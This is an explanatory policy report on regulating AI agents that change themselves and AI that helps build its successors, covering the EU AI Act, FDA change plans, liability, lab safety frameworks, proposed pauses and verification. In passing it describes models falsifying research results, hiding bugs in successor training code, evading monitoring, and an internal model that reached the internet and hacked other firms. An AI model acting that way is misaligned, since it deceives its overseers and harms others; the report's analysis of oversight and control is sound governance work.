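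This judgement is based on published cases, so it doesn't show what share of deployed agents keep records. It also covers agents' actions, not the changes they make to themselves. A retailer could log every refund and still have no record of when or why its agent's refund rule changed.

The two main gaps Surapani and colleagues identify are in enforcing permissions when an agent acts and in limiting the combined effect of actions that are each permitted. An agent that learned to refund everyone would exemplify the second gap, because each $40 payment would be within its authority and the problem would be visible only in the total.

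## How the law treats a product that changes after approval

The retailer in the previous section could decide which changes to its agent needed approval. A company that sells medical software has less freedom, because the law requires an assessment before hospitals may use the product. The assessment covers the product as described by its purpose, how it works and how accurately it performs. An agent that changes itself may stop matching that description, even though nobody has decided to sell a different product.

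Suppose a company sells hospitals an agent that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Every night the agent reviews the day's cases and revises its skills, such as its procedure for assessing chest pain. A year later, it also starts retraining its weights on the hospital's records. By then it has been through hundreds of versions, and the assessors saw only the first. Assessing every version would make the agent impractical to sell, but the original assessment would soon mean very little if no later version were assessed.

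### When a change makes a new product

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI for hiring, education and emergency triage, as well as many medical devices. The *provider*, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must first complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider does this assessment itself.

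A *substantial modification* turns the system into a new one that needs a new assessment. Article 3, point 23 of the EU AI Act defines it as a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The intended purpose is the use specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents, including the "specific context and conditions of use". Article 43 requires the new assessment even if the modified system stays with its current user and is not resold.

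The Act is unclear about when a change requires reassessment. Article 3 covers changes by which compliance "is affected", while Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. Under the article, a provider could test the changed system first and reassess it only if the tests show a difference that matters. The recital suggests that a real possibility of such a difference is enough to require reassessment.

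*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, works through examples from hiring. A retailer buys software approved for ranking job applicants, then uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It is much harder to decide whether there is a substantial modification if the retailer only retrains the software on the past year's applications, or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings page. Either change could affect how different groups of applicants fare, although lowering the cut-off changes no code or training data.

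CERRE suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that can matter, and its own list includes fine-tuning, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Until they appear, the best guide is the Blue Guide, the EU's general handbook on product rules. In CERRE's summary, a modification is substantial if it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, or creates a new danger or increases an existing one, so that the product needs extra safeguards. After a substantial modification, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on anything the change didn't affect.

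### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording isn't limited to changes in a model's weights, so an agent that rewrites its own skills plausibly qualifies for the exception.

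The Act doesn't specify how exact the plan has to be. The triage company can't list in advance the sentences its agent will write, but it could set limits. For example, it could let the agent reorder its questions and adjust its blood pressure thresholds, but not change the list of symptoms that always get urgency 1. It could also require every new version to miss no more than 2% of the emergencies in a fixed test. CERRE reads the exception as covering changes learned from users if the company anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits of the risk assessment.

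A company has a reason to write a broad plan, since it will then need fewer reassessments. But the broader the plan, the less the initial assessment establishes, because the assessor has to approve versions that don't exist yet.

Much then depends on how many emergencies the test contains. Suppose it has 200, so a version may miss at most four. A version that really misses 4% of emergencies, twice the limit, would still pass about one time in ten, and an agent that proposes a new version every night has many chances to get one past the test. With 2,000 emergencies and a limit of 40 misses, such a version would almost never pass.

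Small changes can also add up, but the definition refers to "a change", which leaves unclear whether a provider must consider 300 minor revisions together. CERRE suggests that the Commission could require a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has amounted to a substantial modification. Gong and colleagues similarly advise comparing the newest version with the original as well as with its predecessor. CERRE warns that a periodic check would add to companies' costs, and recommends that routine updates generally stay outside the rules. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient reading, are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, although CERRE describes the work as academically independent.

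### Records, monitoring and feedback loops

Other parts of the Act apply whether or not a change is substantial. A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify a substantial modification (Article 12, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For an agent that edits itself, the log would need to cover the edits as well as the triage decisions. The provider must also describe any changes it planned in advance in the instructions for use it gives the hospital (Article 13).

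Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, for as long as it is in use, to check whether it still complies. This monitoring matters most for changes that seemed harmless when the agent made them.

Article 15(4) deals with *feedback loops*, in which a system's output influences the data it later learns from. Suppose 10 of 100 patients with an unusual kind of chest pain are having a heart attack. The agent rates all 100 as low urgency, so doctors test only 20 of them and find 2 of the 10 heart attacks. If the hospital records everyone else as healthy, the rate appears to be 2%, and the agent revises its skill to rank such patients even lower. Doctors then test fewer of them, and the apparent rate falls again.

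The provider must design a learning system to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs in this way, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. One such measure would be testing a random sample of patients whom the agent ranked as low priority. This duty addresses the cause of the problem more directly than the rule on substantial modification, but providers and regulators could easily disagree about what "as far as possible" requires.

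### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are, or form part of, regulated products such as medical devices.

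Systems already on the market by then are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". If a company has sold one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model unchanged. A self-changing agent might lose this exemption without any decision by the company, if one of its revisions counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed, which may affect many public hospitals.

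### Modifying a general-purpose model

The triage agent probably runs on a general-purpose model that another company trained. The AI Act places separate duties on the providers of such models, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible after somebody else modifies one. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, its capabilities or its *systemic risk*, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

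The guidelines' main test for a significant change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that can't determine or estimate the original figure should set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other models. Fine-tuning on one hospital's records would normally fall far below either threshold.

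The limit applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission – Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it takes. An outsider that crosses the limit takes on duties only for its own modification. Models that a company uses purely internally are partly exempt, but CERRE notes that the exemption doesn't cover uses that affect people's rights or are essential to a service for others, so a hospital probably couldn't rely on it for triage.

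Lawyers and officials describe the compute limit differently. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as the specific point at which a modifier becomes a provider. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats the change in generality, capabilities or risk as the real test and compute as a rule of thumb. The difference matters when a small training run has a large effect, such as removing a model's safety training. The company that did this is not a provider if compute is decisive, but might be if compute is only an indicator.

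Edits to instructions and skills fall outside the measure because they involve no training. Even if the compute for writing them counted, it would be tiny. Improving one skill in Tao and colleagues' experiments took about 8.8 million tokens. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so one improvement takes at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. An agent that improved one skill every night for a year would use about a five-thousandth of the limit for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations.

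Yet edits to a harness can make an agent much more capable, as they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Although the guidelines are about models, the rules on substantial modification still cover edits to a high-risk agent's harness. But an agent with no high-risk purpose can become far more capable by editing its own harness without triggering either set of rules.

### Change control plans in the United States

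The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles planned changes to medical devices through a *predetermined change control plan*, which the manufacturer submits with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again each time. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

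Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes the plan's three parts. For the triage agent, they might look like this:

| Part | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retraining the weights every three months on new cases, with the same inputs and the same five levels of urgency |
| Protocol | How the company collects the data, a test on 5,000 cases kept out of training, minimum accuracy for each age group, and a return to the old version if the new one fails |
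| Impact assessment | The benefit of fitting local patients better, the risk of doing worse on rare conditions, and how the protocol limits that risk |

Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that the plans may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve over time. Their main advantage over the EU's exception is that the regulator authorises the testing protocol as well as the change. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the final guidance differs little from the draft, except that it covers AI in general, not only machine learning.

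There is little public evidence on how manufacturers have used these plans or how often an authorised change has gone wrong, so the case for them rests mostly on their design. That design suits the quarterly retraining much better than the nightly revisions. The manufacturer knows in advance what retraining will change and how to measure the result, but it doesn't know what the agent will write in a revision. It could describe a narrow kind of revision in the plan, such as adjusting numerical thresholds within a set range, and test every instance. But if the agent finds that it could make better decisions by also considering how patients arrived, the plan wouldn't cover that change. The manufacturer would have to block it or go back to the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

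### Liability when a product learns

Compensation for injured patients comes from liability law, not approval rules. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) identifies the new Product Liability Directive as now the main route to compensation for consumers harmed by AI in the EU, because the Commission shelved a separate directive on AI liability. The injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on a device or over a network.

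A court must consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a product is defective. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, these include the effect of the product's ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product, but the directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software or updates within their control. Under its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The triage company would therefore struggle to avoid liability by arguing that its agent learned the mistake after sale.

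Liability normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, or up to 25 years in exceptional cases. The ten years start again if the product is substantially modified. The preamble treats a product that has changed substantially through continuous learning as newly marketed when it changes, so an agent that keeps learning could in principle keep extending its manufacturer's liability.

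The directive applies to products marketed or put into service from 9 December 2026. Its original wording would have excluded products marketed on that day, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought them in. A triage agent sold in November 2026 falls under the 1985 directive, but it could come under the new one if it changes substantially through learning in 2027.

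### The triage agent under each rule

The clearest answers concern changes that the company either planned carefully or could not possibly have included in the original purpose:

| Rule | Nightly skill revisions | Retraining the weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, planned changes | No new assessment if the revisions stay within documented and assessed limits | The same, if the company planned the retraining |
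| AI Act, unplanned new purpose | New assessment, for example if the agent starts allocating intensive-care beds | The same |
| Guidelines on general-purpose models | Not a modification of the model | The hospital doesn't become the model's provider below the compute limit, at least on the Commission's reading |
| FDA plan | Covers only the kinds of revision it describes | Covers scheduled retraining that passes the protocol |
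| Product Liability Directive | The company is liable if a learned defect injures a patient | The same, if the company controls the retraining |

The law becomes unclear when a change widens the agent's existing purpose. If the instructions limit the agent to assessing adults and it learns to assess children, this looks like a new purpose under the wording of Article 3, because the "conditions of use" have changed. But CERRE considers similar expansions within one listed use ambiguous, such as extending hiring software from entry-level jobs to all jobs, and asks the Commission to set a threshold.

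The agent is probably both a listed high-risk use and a medical device, which creates a second difficulty. The Digital Omnibus requires the provider to follow the procedure for medical devices, but it doesn't specify which of the two starting dates applies to a system that qualifies on both grounds. The choice of procedure also leaves open how to treat learning. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the AI Act's exception for planned changes fits with the Medical Device Regulation. A revision that needs no new assessment under the AI Act might therefore still need one under the rules for devices.

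It may also be hard to establish who made the change. If the hospital retrains the weights for a purpose the company never planned, and this is a substantial modification, the hospital becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the Digital Omnibus, the company is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must give the hospital technical documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. With the nightly revisions, the company wrote the learning procedure, the hospital supplied the cases, and nobody chose the particular edit. The natural reading is that the company remains responsible for what its procedure produces, but the Act's rules on modification assume that a person or organisation made the change.

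A related problem is that general-purpose agents may drift into high-risk work that nobody assigned to them. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. CERRE argues that further guidance is needed on who is responsible when that purpose emerges from the agent's own behaviour.

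Finally, a change that is harmless in one system can be dangerous in another that depends on it. In CERRE's hospital example, software that scores the risk of surgery receives a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Another vendor's ward alarm system uses those scores to set its sensitivity, with looser limits for low-risk patients. After the update, the scores no longer mean what they did when the alarm's makers tested it, so the alarm may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither product has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. If the alarm relied on the triage agent's urgency levels instead, the same could happen after any of the agent's nightly revisions.

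## Rules and proposals for AI that develops AI

The rules for medical devices and high-risk systems take effect when a company sells a product. A model can help build its successor for months before anyone outside the company may use it, and the company might never sell it. For example, a company might finish training a model in January and have it write code, choose data and design safety tests for the next one. If outside experts test the January model in May, before its release, and find that it sometimes falsifies results, its work will already have shaped the successor.

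To act earlier, governments need to know what such a model is doing, and someone needs the authority to stop it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external release and could not track those used inside companies. It also warned of *adaptation lag*, in which a model's abilities grow faster than safety measures and laws can adapt. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and copies of a model could add the equivalent of millions more, which is a reason to expect the lag to grow.

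### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that sets levels of AI research ability at which the company must take extra precautions. They revise these documents often. The table compares one 2025 version of each: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September).

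| Company | Threshold | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Stronger security |
| OpenAI | Fully automated AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Stronger security, and a written case that the company has reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level |
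| Anthropic | The model dramatically speeds up AI progress | Still stronger security |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress runs well above its historical rate because of the model | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind | The model can replace any team of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost | The same, with still stronger security |

Insiders make the decision at all three companies, and they can also change the thresholds. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group makes recommendations, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide together. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal governance bodies.

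Some of these thresholds measure what a model can do, and others measure the pace of research. A company can test a model's abilities before using it, but it can only learn how much the model has sped up research after the model has contributed. METR's estimates for Anthropic fell on both sides of the company's doubling threshold, so the choice of analysis could determine whether the company is judged to have crossed it.

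Better security also addresses only part of the danger. In early 2025, Google DeepMind described the risk as one of "misuse", in which somebody uses a model to obtain other powerful models unsafely (quoted in Clymer and colleagues). Securing model weights helps prevent theft, but it does much less to stop an agent from falsifying a safety experiment or hiding bugs in the code that trains its successor, which Clymer and colleagues treat as a separate threat.

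### What the law requires inside a company

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue of at least $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models that only their own staff use. SB 53 also requires them to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

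*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, points out that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. A company doesn't have to reveal how much of its research AI carries out or how often people review that work. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, so the public might learn more from a whistleblower than from a company's published framework.

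The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life, and to protect the model's weights from insiders and from the model itself. But the main report to the EU's AI Office is linked to putting a model on the market, so companies may not have to submit one for a model they keep in-house.

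Two bills in the US Congress would go further. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require a report on any internal model that has shown it can materially accelerate AI research "when unprompted". The "unprompted" condition could exclude most of what companies now do, because their agents usually speed up research when researchers tell them to.

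### The delays and limits of November 2026

Companies can also slow down voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvement of AI capabilities to give risk prevention time to keep up (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The follow-up, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken on its own. Amodei still opposes a full stop because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible.

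Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

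Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
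|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks until automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

The pretraining delay has little effect in the forecast because the company's other research continues, while the waits have more because they recur with each model. The figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. He favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate what these measures achieve.

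A fixed wait has more effect as research speeds up. If a better model arrives every 90 days, a 14-day wait means researchers use the older one about 16% of the time. If one arrives every 20 days, the figure is 70%. But Amodei's proposed law would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to qualify. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it applies to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

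OpenAI, through its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that companies agree on common capability limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. His main metric is *perplexity*, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next fragment of text. Roughly, a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report its logarithm, the *loss*, and lower values mean better predictions.

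According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's unpublished code, and models began solving open mathematical problems once loss fell to about 0.76. If these losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small change in loss can therefore correspond to a large change in ability.

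Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and calls loss an excellent research tool, but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Companies can change the measured loss by changing how they train or test. And a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

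oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. That is a serious problem for a limit based on loss alone, although Pachocki's proposal also allows other measurements. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

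Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not their levels. A common limit would require a common test, which the companies would have to keep out of everyone's training data. The Rupture Brief also reports that neither of OpenAI's two essays provides for outside checks. In June, OpenAI had instead argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

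### Proposals for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement alone was a priority for the next Congress.

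In September, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, backed a call by the UN's human rights chief for countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). Its president, Anthony Aguirre, told the Associated Press that fully automating AI research was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" (Fortune, 2026, *What is recursive self-improvement?*). Three civil society groups also urged limits in a joint statement during the UN General Assembly (AI Safety Connect, 2026, *Statement on RSI 2026*).

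If nobody can yet confirm that an AI system's successor shares its makers' aims, and the system could produce several successors before anyone notices a fault, it makes sense to ban recursive self-improvement before it begins, even if a bad outcome isn't certain. Lifland argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would resume development only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead.

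A narrow ban would be easier to pass than a broad one but harder to define, because the disagreement over what counts as recursive self-improvement would become a legal dispute. A loose definition would outlaw ordinary programming tools. Under a strict one, a company could comply by having an employee approve each step without understanding it. Amodei suggests his waiting period as a way to draw a line in between.

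### Proposals to manage the work

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors work at Chinese, American and other institutions. It sets two thresholds. A company reaches the first when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. A company whose agents write 90% of its code may already have reached it. Clymer and colleagues say that by this point the company should understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models, and be able to detect agents that misuse its chips.

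At the second, much higher threshold, agents could quickly become able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They could gain this ability within a year, for example, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the compute of a leading training run. By that point, companies should promptly tell their governments about catastrophic risks and be able to protect their software from both well-funded attackers and their own models. Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as nonbinding communication tools. They estimated that most of the safety practices would take over two years to prepare, so a company that began when the paper appeared would still not be ready.

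The Institute for Progress wants the government to prepare for a slowdown without starting one yet. Fist and colleagues respond to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated research. Their report turns that request into an if-then rule. Analysts would identify which research activities carry severe risks and at what level. If a company crossed that level, it would have incentives to move its chips and staff to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

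The report's 23 recommendations are meant to be worth following even if the risk turns out to be small. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main centre of AI expertise, which could place staff inside companies. But the report leaves the hardest part, setting the thresholds, for later. A related initiative at the Institute for Security and Technology aims to develop oversight for models capable of improving themselves. Jackson examines which arrangements need stronger safeguards than routine AI development does.

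The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, think a moratorium would need an agreement among all the leading developers, and see none coming. Their plan therefore assumes that the research goes ahead, and takes some decisions away from the company:

- **Records.** A gateway outside the model's control logs every action, and someone outside the company keeps a copy.
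- **Approval.** Researchers sort planned actions by risk in advance. Routine work proceeds at full speed, but changes to how the next model is trained or tested need a written case and a person's consent.
- **Stopping.** Several monitoring systems can each freeze the work immediately. Only a person on an external review panel can restart it.
- **Successors.** A person must approve the creation or promotion of every new model.
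- **Appeal to government.** The panel reports to a new government body and can bypass the company's board.

Ginns and colleagues tested the plan on five hypothetical incidents, each based on behaviour that AI systems have shown in experiments. They judged that the plan would have stopped three before they took effect, and that in the other two some harm would already have happened. Because they also designed the plan, the exercise is more useful for finding gaps than for estimating how often the plan would work.

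The plan would also be hard to put in place. One of the monitors has to come from a rival AI provider, and few companies would let a competitor's model watch their most valuable research unless the law required it. Human approval is an effective check only if the reviewers can understand what they are approving. A two-week review would add little to a six-month project, but it would more than double the length of a ten-day one. The company would then press for a shorter review just as the work became harder to follow.

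It isn't even clear what the reviewers should look for. In October 2026, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who studies game theory, joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he recalls suggestions ranging from better cybersecurity to a deep understanding of alignment to a guarantee that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He concludes that some participants were imagining a better version of today's AI, while others were imagining one whose reasoning people could no longer understand at all.

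### The case against regulating early

Some experts doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration is close. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the strengths of the links in the feedback loops between better AI and faster AI research. For example, if a 10% gain in AI ability led to 5% more research effort, and 5% more effort led to a further 2.5% gain in ability, each gain would produce another only a quarter as large, and the process would die out. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the real loops are also currently too weak to sustain themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger.

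Others distrust the source of the warnings. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation in its share sale when METR published its assessment. Conitzer accepts that scepticism is natural but doubts that any company would advertise how much damage its product could do.

A rule can do harm even if the risk is real. When Amodei called in June for mandatory testing, including tests for automated research, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted renewed accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its dominance. SB 53 and the RAISE Act try to avoid favouring large companies by setting a revenue threshold, but startups dispute that it spares them the cost of compliance, according to Lawfare. Rules that slow research would also delay benefits such as new medicines. Fist and colleagues add that a government caught unprepared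 might respond with a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

These arguments are stronger against bans and licensing than against disclosure. Reporting how much research AI carries out is a small burden for a large company, and the results would help settle whether the sceptics are right. As of August 2026, one independent set of benchmarks showed no recent acceleration, while Anthropic's own data did. Fist and colleagues recommend that companies publish such figures voluntarily and that the law require them to disclose only information about risk management.

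### When a rival may start first

A company that considers recursive self-improvement dangerous may still start if it expects a rival to do so. People often call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Conitzer tests that claim with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to start. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1, and each process that starts does expected damage *r* to both players. One player's result is:

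| | Rival starts | Rival doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| **Player starts** | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| **Player doesn't start** | −*r* | 0 |

In both columns, starting changes the player's result by 1 − *r*. The player should therefore start whenever *r* is below 1, whatever the rival does. But both starting is better than neither starting only if 1 − 2*r* is above zero, which means that *r* must be below ½. Conitzer works through three values:

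| Damage *r* | Best choice for each | Result for each | Result if neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Start | ½ | 0 |
| ¾ | Start | −½ | 0 |
| 1½ | Don't start | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the last row, starting is a mistake even for a purely selfish player, so no agreement is needed to prevent it.

The game changes if the second process adds no risk. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. The damage is then *r* whether one player starts or both do. With *r* at 1½, the results are:

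| | Rival starts | Rival doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| **Player starts** | −½ | −½ |
| **Player doesn't start** | −1½ | 0 |

The player should hold back if the rival does, but does better by joining in if the rival starts, because the danger then exists anyway and joining at least brings the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but each may do so if the other already does. He suggests that the neighbours could drift into this position out of habit, if they had always lit small, harmless candles and then only large ones became available.

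Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two versions. Even if a second process added half as much damage as the first, joining a rival would still be worthwhile at this level of risk, because it would bring a benefit of 1 and add only ¾ in damage.

The difference affects what an agreement must include. In the Stag Hunt, each player is willing to hold back once it knows that the other has, so reliable inspection could be enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by going ahead even when it knows that the other has held back, so the agreement also needs penalties. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which is how a player in a Stag Hunt would behave.

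The game leaves out disagreement about the risk. Suppose one company believes that *r* is ¼ and its rival believes it is 1½. The first company starts whatever its rival does. In the version where a second process adds no risk, the worried rival then starts too. One optimistic company is enough to start the race, and inspections won't change its decision. Stopping it would take a law or better evidence of the danger.

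### International agreements and how to check them

In September 2026, several heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel welcomed it as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies alone can't manage the risks of AI, and said world leaders had called for an international institution to govern AI. Brakel also warned governments not to shield companies from liability in return for their cooperation.

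Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). America and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents, according to Amodei. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, but neither country can use it to check whether the other is keeping a promise to slow down.

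Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, as Anthropic points out, and they use chips that also have ordinary purposes. Whoever secretly continues training during a pause could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify agreements on complex technology, but such verification systems took decades to build. A pause would also need rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

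What inspectors would have to see depends on the rule:

| Rule | What inspectors would need |
|---|---|
| No large training runs | Power use at data centres, and a way to tell what the chips are doing |
| A wait before new models do research | Records of which model each research team uses |
| A limit on perplexity | Access to the model and a secret test common to all companies |
| Human approval of each successor | Records that the company can't alter, and evidence that the reviewers understood the case |

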